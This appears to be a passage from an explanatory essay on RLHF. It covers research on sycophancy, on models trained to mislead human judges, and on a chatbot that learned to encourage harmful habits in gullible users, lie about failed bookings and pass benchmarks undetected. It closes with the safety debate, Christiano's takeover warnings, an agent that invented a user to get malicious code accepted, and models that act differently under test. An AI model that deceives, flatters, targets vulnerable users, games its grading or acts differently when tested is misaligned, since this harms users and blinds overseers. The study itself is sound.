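So agreement becomes more common whenever m_A is larger than m_C. The highest scores dominate these averages, so this can happen even if people usually prefer to be corrected. In an invented example, the model agrees with a mistake 20 percent of the time, and every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers are clumsy and score 0, but one in ten is charming and scores 3, so the average score for agreement is only 0.3.

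| Training | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Light (β = 2) | 17% |
| Harder (β = 1) | 21% |
| Hardest (β = 0.5) | 58% |

Light training makes the model slightly more honest, but harder training on exactly the same scores shifts it towards the few charming answers. In the over-optimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues, the problem arose because the reward model's scores diverged from its labels. Here, training will increase agreement with the mistake even if the reward model predicts people's ratings perfectly.

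Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions in which a user suggests or defends a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

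Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results in Claude 2. During its reinforcement learning, the model tailored its feedback more to what the user liked and repeated more of the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common.

### Flattery from other sources

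Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so a reward for approval cannot be the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. Models fresh from pretraining already favoured an answer that the prompt attributed to somebody, and favoured it more when that person was a professor than when they were an unreliable stranger.

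Those models mostly kept their answer when a user merely objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version gave in more often. In the OLMo 2 family, models gave in more often after each stage of further training. In the Tülu 3 family, they gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced this.

OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). But in most of the pairs of answers used for this training, no person had chosen the better one. In many pairs, a strong model's answer was simply assumed to be better than a weak model's, and GPT judged many of the others. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a language model to look for flattery in the preferred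 answers and could not trace the behaviour to them. Filtering out 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly.

Preference training can also help. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measured how often a model's advice overlooks the user's goal. On cases designed to lead a sympathetic adviser into this mistake, OLMo 2's rate fell from 28.5 to 7.7 percent during preference training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that the stage at which sycophancy forms depends on the training recipe. These results show that learning from preferences does not always make a model flatter people more. They are limited evidence about training on users' ratings, because models supplied many of the preferences.

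### Wrong answers that look right

Training for approval can also reward answers for being convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and defend its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program. The last two columns of the table cover only cases that the models got wrong both before and after training.

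| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, votes from a public chatbot site | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The question-answering model learned to invent more persuasive evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests the judges thought of.

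Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of this. The training program cut the stories so short that the model usually could not have known the answer, and the reward model did not see the story at all, so bluffing was the best available strategy. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they did not repeat the tests with people. Wen's group defended the restricted view as realistic, because a hurried judge cannot check a long document either. The original result is therefore good evidence about training in which neither the model nor its judge has the facts, but not about how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead.

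### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Carroll had earlier worked on a study of ratings from users rather than labelers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on the reactions of simulated users in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
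| A user wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Support for the wish | To encourage the habit |
| A booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | No mention of an error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | Later messages, if the user tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
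| A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Another copy of Llama played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10, except in the third setting, where GPT-4o mini did so. The program treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on them with KTO, the method for single ratings. It then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

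The chatbot behaved well almost everywhere at first, but within a few rounds it learned the harmful behaviour, which then became more extreme. For example, one simulated user was a pharmacist with a lottery habit who was considering selling medication from work. The trained chatbot praised the plan as clever and compared the theft to a temporary loan. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

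In the first setting, Williams and colleagues made most users rate sensibly and only 2 percent reward encouragement of harmful habits. The chatbot could read notes about each user, and the notes on the 2 percent implied that they were gullible or too dependent on it. It learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. In another test, half the users rewarded such encouragement, and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to give the bad advice to users who liked red.

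When two groups reward different answers, the chatbot gets the most reward by treating them differently. The limit on flattery that people's average ratings suggest does not apply to a model that can tell users apart. The way examples were selected may have made this easier. If the highest ratings came mainly from the 2 percent, their conversations could have supplied nearly a third of the thumbs-up examples. Williams and colleagues point out that labelers' feedback is safer in this respect, because a model usually has no information about the labeler who will judge it.

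The chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests did not detect the problem.

### Safety data and a filtering judge

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed examples of good behaviour from public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the first setting, though they improved the chatbot's benchmark scores.

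The second remedy was a judge, GPT-4o mini, that removed conversations from the training data if the chatbot had behaved harmfully, whatever the user's rating. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of written principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. The judge often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking at all.

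In the first and last settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that passed.

### What simulated users can show

The experiments show that if some users reward harmful answers, a simple algorithm can find those answers through random variation in what the chatbot writes, even when the chatbot has already had safety training. The experiments cannot show how many real people would reward such answers, because the researchers built that weakness into the simulated users. The researchers also accept that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The simulated users rated every conversation, while most real users rate almost none. And because the same model usually played both the chatbot and the user, the chatbot may have exploited quirks of Llama that people don't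 share.

Meta's live tests used real people's reactions and produced cheerfulness and misplaced goodbyes, but nothing as harmful as this. However, Meta also rewarded helpfulness and safety. Repeating the experiment of Williams and colleagues on real users would be expensive and, for conversations about addiction or violence, hard to justify. A few real users may also distort a model by voting strategically.

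### Complaints, penalties and later ratings

A thumbs-down often marks a real fault, as users' flags did for GPT-4. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that negative judgements are a sounder basis for training than positive preferences. When people choose the better of two answers, they combine many considerations into one choice, which still reflects surface features such as agreement with the user. The booking experiment is a counterexample, because the simulated users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted an error, so training on those ratings punished honesty.

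Another reward can also hold flattery down. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief. For each agreeing answer, the program subtracts

λ = β log(m_A / m_C)

if m_A is larger than m_C, and nothing otherwise. In the invented example with β at 0.5, λ is 0.86, which brings agreement back from 58 to 20 percent. The penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief, and training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers. OpenAI's sycophancy score for GPT-5 relies on the same idea.

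Sharma and colleagues tested a simpler correction. They had the Claude 2 reward model score each conversation with a short exchange added at the start, in which the user asks for truthful answers. The answers picked this way were consistently less sycophantic, but could still have been improved. On the hardest misconceptions, when the ordinary reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to flatter, about 75 percent of the answers it picked were still sycophantic. An ideal judge would have reduced this to about 25 percent.

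Companies could also ask for ratings later, since a traveller who discovers at the airport that there is no booking will not give the chatbot a thumbs-up. But the delay has to be long enough for the harm to appear. In the third setting, simulated users rated later messages after acting on the advice, and still rewarded the chatbot because they had enjoyed themselves. GPT-4o's flattering test version brought more people back each day, so a delay of one day is probably too short as well.

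The alternative is to reward the outcome itself. Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were correct, instead of on a stand-in for human approval. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This works for programs with tests and questions with answer keys, but a question such as whether to leave a marriage has no answer key.

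## Whether moving RLHF to language models served safety

Several of the people who brought RLHF to language models, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, worked on AI safety. They expected the method to have serious faults and saw it as a step towards supervising systems more capable than people. RLHF also helped turn language models into products, and safety researchers disagree about whether the benefits to safety justified that. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, Buck Shlegeris, writing as Buck (2022), complained that the debate often conflates separate questions, such as whether RLHF could align powerful AI and whether research on it merely makes AI more capable.

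### What the builders said at the time

In 2018 Leike, then at DeepMind, and his co-authors set out a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They assumed that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. For results that people can't judge alone, they proposed recursive reward modelling. People train a simple assistant with a learned reward, use it to help them judge a more capable system, then use that system to help judge the next. To help people judge a fantasy novel, for example, assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. The researchers did not know whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next.

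They stressed that the plan was not guaranteed to achieve alignment, and called reward gaming possibly its greatest weakness. They also wanted the method to be economical and commercially appealing, because developers would have a reason to build unaligned systems if aligned ones cost more or performed worse.

The InstructGPT team reported in 2022 that its method met this aim. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second). Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 and PPO took 60, together less than 2 percent of the computing used for pretraining. Because labelers preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 over a hundred times its size, the team concluded that, for its customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. It acknowledged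 that work on current systems does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano, who had left OpenAI in early 2021, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), two months after ChatGPT's release. In his view, the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people evaluate a system's actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to had a more mundane objection, that human evaluations would cost too much.

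He argued that researchers had to try the simple method before they could work productively on harder problems. People are hard to interest in a problem that RLHF would leave unsolved until someone has built RLHF and seen the problem. He also thought the safety community took weak arguments too seriously, and building RLHF lets researchers check their predictions. Research published in 2022 supports him here. Gao and colleagues could measure over-optimisation, which safety researchers had predicted in 2016, only because working reward models existed. But their experiments did not require a product with millions of users.

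Christiano also saw RLHF as a base for supervising stronger systems. Debate and recursive reward modelling both learn a reward from a judge whose time is limited, so they need many of the same techniques as RLHF. Leike argues similarly in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an AI assistant makes evaluation easier for a person, and that the assistant's own work should be easier to evaluate. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which helped people find errors in code, is a modest example of such an assistant.

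In the comments, Christiano conceded that he had misjudged the timing. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. The objection he found most compelling was that safety researchers could have let others build RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that worked on smaller models.

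He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thought that holding it back could backfire, because people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would then be more abrupt when they realised their mistake.

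### Faults that RLHF can repair and faults it can hide

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) distinguish problems that better practice could fix from limits of the method itself. They call a problem fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. The table gives some of their examples.

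| Part of the method | Repairable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| People's judgements | Careless mistakes, or a view that hides something important | People judge difficult tasks badly and can be misled |
| Reward model | Testing it is difficult and expensive | One reward function can't represent people who disagree |
| Policy | Its answers become less varied | It can fail in new situations even if every reward in training was correct |

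The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object belongs in the middle column, since a better view solved the problem. A better view isn't always enough. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check summaries missed over half of the critical errors. They admit that the distinction between the two categories isn't sharp, and they recommend combining RLHF with other safeguards that fail in different ways.

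Christiano would agree with much of this, since he had called RLHF a basic solution. The critics' more serious charge is that RLHF makes the remaining problems harder to find. Engineers usually improve a system by noticing a fault, fixing it and looking again. Training for approval removes the faults that evaluators notice and can leave or even reward the ones they miss. Casper and colleagues warn that many of RLHF's failures will be ones that "humans struggle to notice".

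Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train a model with a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results. He also thought that without RLHF, companies would hide embarrassing faults by cruder means, so its absence would not force anyone to find a deeper solution.

The evidence since then supports parts of both arguments. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to give harmful advice to a small group of simulated users while passing standard tests. This is the kind of hidden failure the critics feared, but also the kind of laboratory example Christiano hoped RLHF would make possible. Outside the laboratory, users quickly noticed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. OpenAI restored an earlier version and added tests for sycophancy, but the earlier version was also sycophantic.

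Some critics also consider RLHF less safe than imitation, because it changes a model's picture of the world unpredictably. Part of their evidence was a report of oddly repetitive answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI had trained that model by supervised fine-tuning, without PPO. Christiano suspected the difference in safety was small, but said only experiments could settle the question.

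### How much RLHF added to ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the discussion took place, attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He argued that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. When UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

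Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside large companies. Christiano accepted that an increase of 2 to 5 percent was plausible. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both guesses are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the effect of RLHF alone would be smaller.

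The evidence is mixed on how much RLHF improved the product. Christiano had seen only modest differences between text-davinci-002 and the PPO-trained text-davinci-003. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy to use, and because the public hadn't realised how good language models had become. InstructGPT's 73 percent win rate over a model trained only on demonstrations is a larger advantage than "nearly as well" suggests, but OpenAI had sold models trained without PPO for most of 2022.

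Human ratings had shaped those models too. One commenter noted that some people use "RLHF" only for reinforcement learning against a reward model, while others include any training on answers that people have scored. Christiano's claim that RLHF added little is much more plausible under the narrow definition.

Habryka's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which became hostile to users in February 2023. Habryka cited another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and argued that the result was not commercially viable. Average preference scores could miss this benefit of RLHF, because a few outbursts can cost a company more than it earns from slightly better answers. Another commenter blamed poor training, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney,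 so the case is weak evidence for either side.

### What would have happened otherwise

How much safety researchers accelerated AI depends not only on how much RLHF contributed but also on when somebody else would have built it. Habryka pointed out that, among laboratories focused on making AI more capable, only OpenAI and Anthropic had their own RLHF systems before ChatGPT, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind trained a chatbot on human judgements in 2022, but its team included Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language work. Christiano, however, thought John Schulman, whose team he credited with ChatGPT, would have built RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety work.

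Some evidence supports Christiano's view. In 2019 Böhm and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, also used a reward model fitted to people's ratings to train summarisers. So the idea did not depend on OpenAI's language team, although turning it into a product took far more computing and engineering.

Another commenter argued that the work was useless if others would have built RLHF anyway, and harmful if they would not. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that any harm must be weighed against the benefits. This answers the dilemma, but if RLHF was bound to arrive, both its commercial effects and its benefits to research came from having it earlier. His defence then depends on those extra years having helped safety more than sales. They could have, because RLHF had little commercial use before 2021, but by his own account the harder methods did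 not yet work.

Some critics argue that safety researchers should leave RLHF to companies, which have a financial reason to fix the faults customers complain about, and study the problems RLHF can't fix. But the two kinds of problem overlap. A company may fix the faults its customers notice with a method that makes other faults worse, and researchers who understand the method are better placed to find those other faults.

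### Human preferences in 2025 and 2026

By July 2023, according to Casper and colleagues, RLHF was a key part of training OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Developers now also use rewards based on checks that a program can run, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or testing code. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, developers use preferences "when there is no right answer", such as when choosing the better poem or the kinder tone.

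AI systems now make some of the judgements that had still been left to people, as in the training of GPT-4 and OLMo 3. This is cheaper than paying people, but Casper and colleagues cite three experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10, 22 and 46 percent of the time. Someone also has to make sure that the model giving the feedback is aligned.

Companies still use people's judgements to train models, as Meta did for its AI characters and OpenAI did for GPT-4o's April 2025 update. But OpenAI has not disclosed how heavily it weights these judgements.

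Language models are increasingly trained in mathematics and programming with automatic checks of their answers, which don't require a model of human preferences. This makes it less likely that RLHF was essential to later progress in those areas. But RLHF may still have sped up that progress indirectly, through the investment that followed ChatGPT and through OpenAI's early work on infrastructure for training language models with reinforcement learning.

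### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026, Christiano, who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, meaning AI systems would be in control and people could not stop them. If development continued as fast as possible, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip".

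Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and the lectures' host, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, regard RLHF as a temporary band-aid. Training rewards AI for scoring well rather than for helping people, and AI systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code, then invented a user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. Field presents this as a case of gaming the grading in RLHF. The warning also applies to the newer methods that reward an agent for passing an automatic check, because that reward can teach it to cheat.

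Christiano also said that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This makes the critics' worry about hidden problems more pressing, because a fault that disappears during testing is hard to correct.

Christiano never claimed in his 2023 defence that RLHF would be enough, so none of this contradicts it. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

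He has become more worried about speed and wants laboratories to stop work on better algorithms "right now", according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In 2023 he had opposed slowing AI down by withholding RLHF. A pause across all the leading laboratories is different from withholding one technique, but his new forecast makes any earlier acceleration more harmful. He told Patel that, without a slowdown, there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If it arrives that soon, his own upper estimate of four weeks for ChatGPT would be about a twelfth of the time left to prepare, and Habryka's sixteen weeks would be nearly a third.
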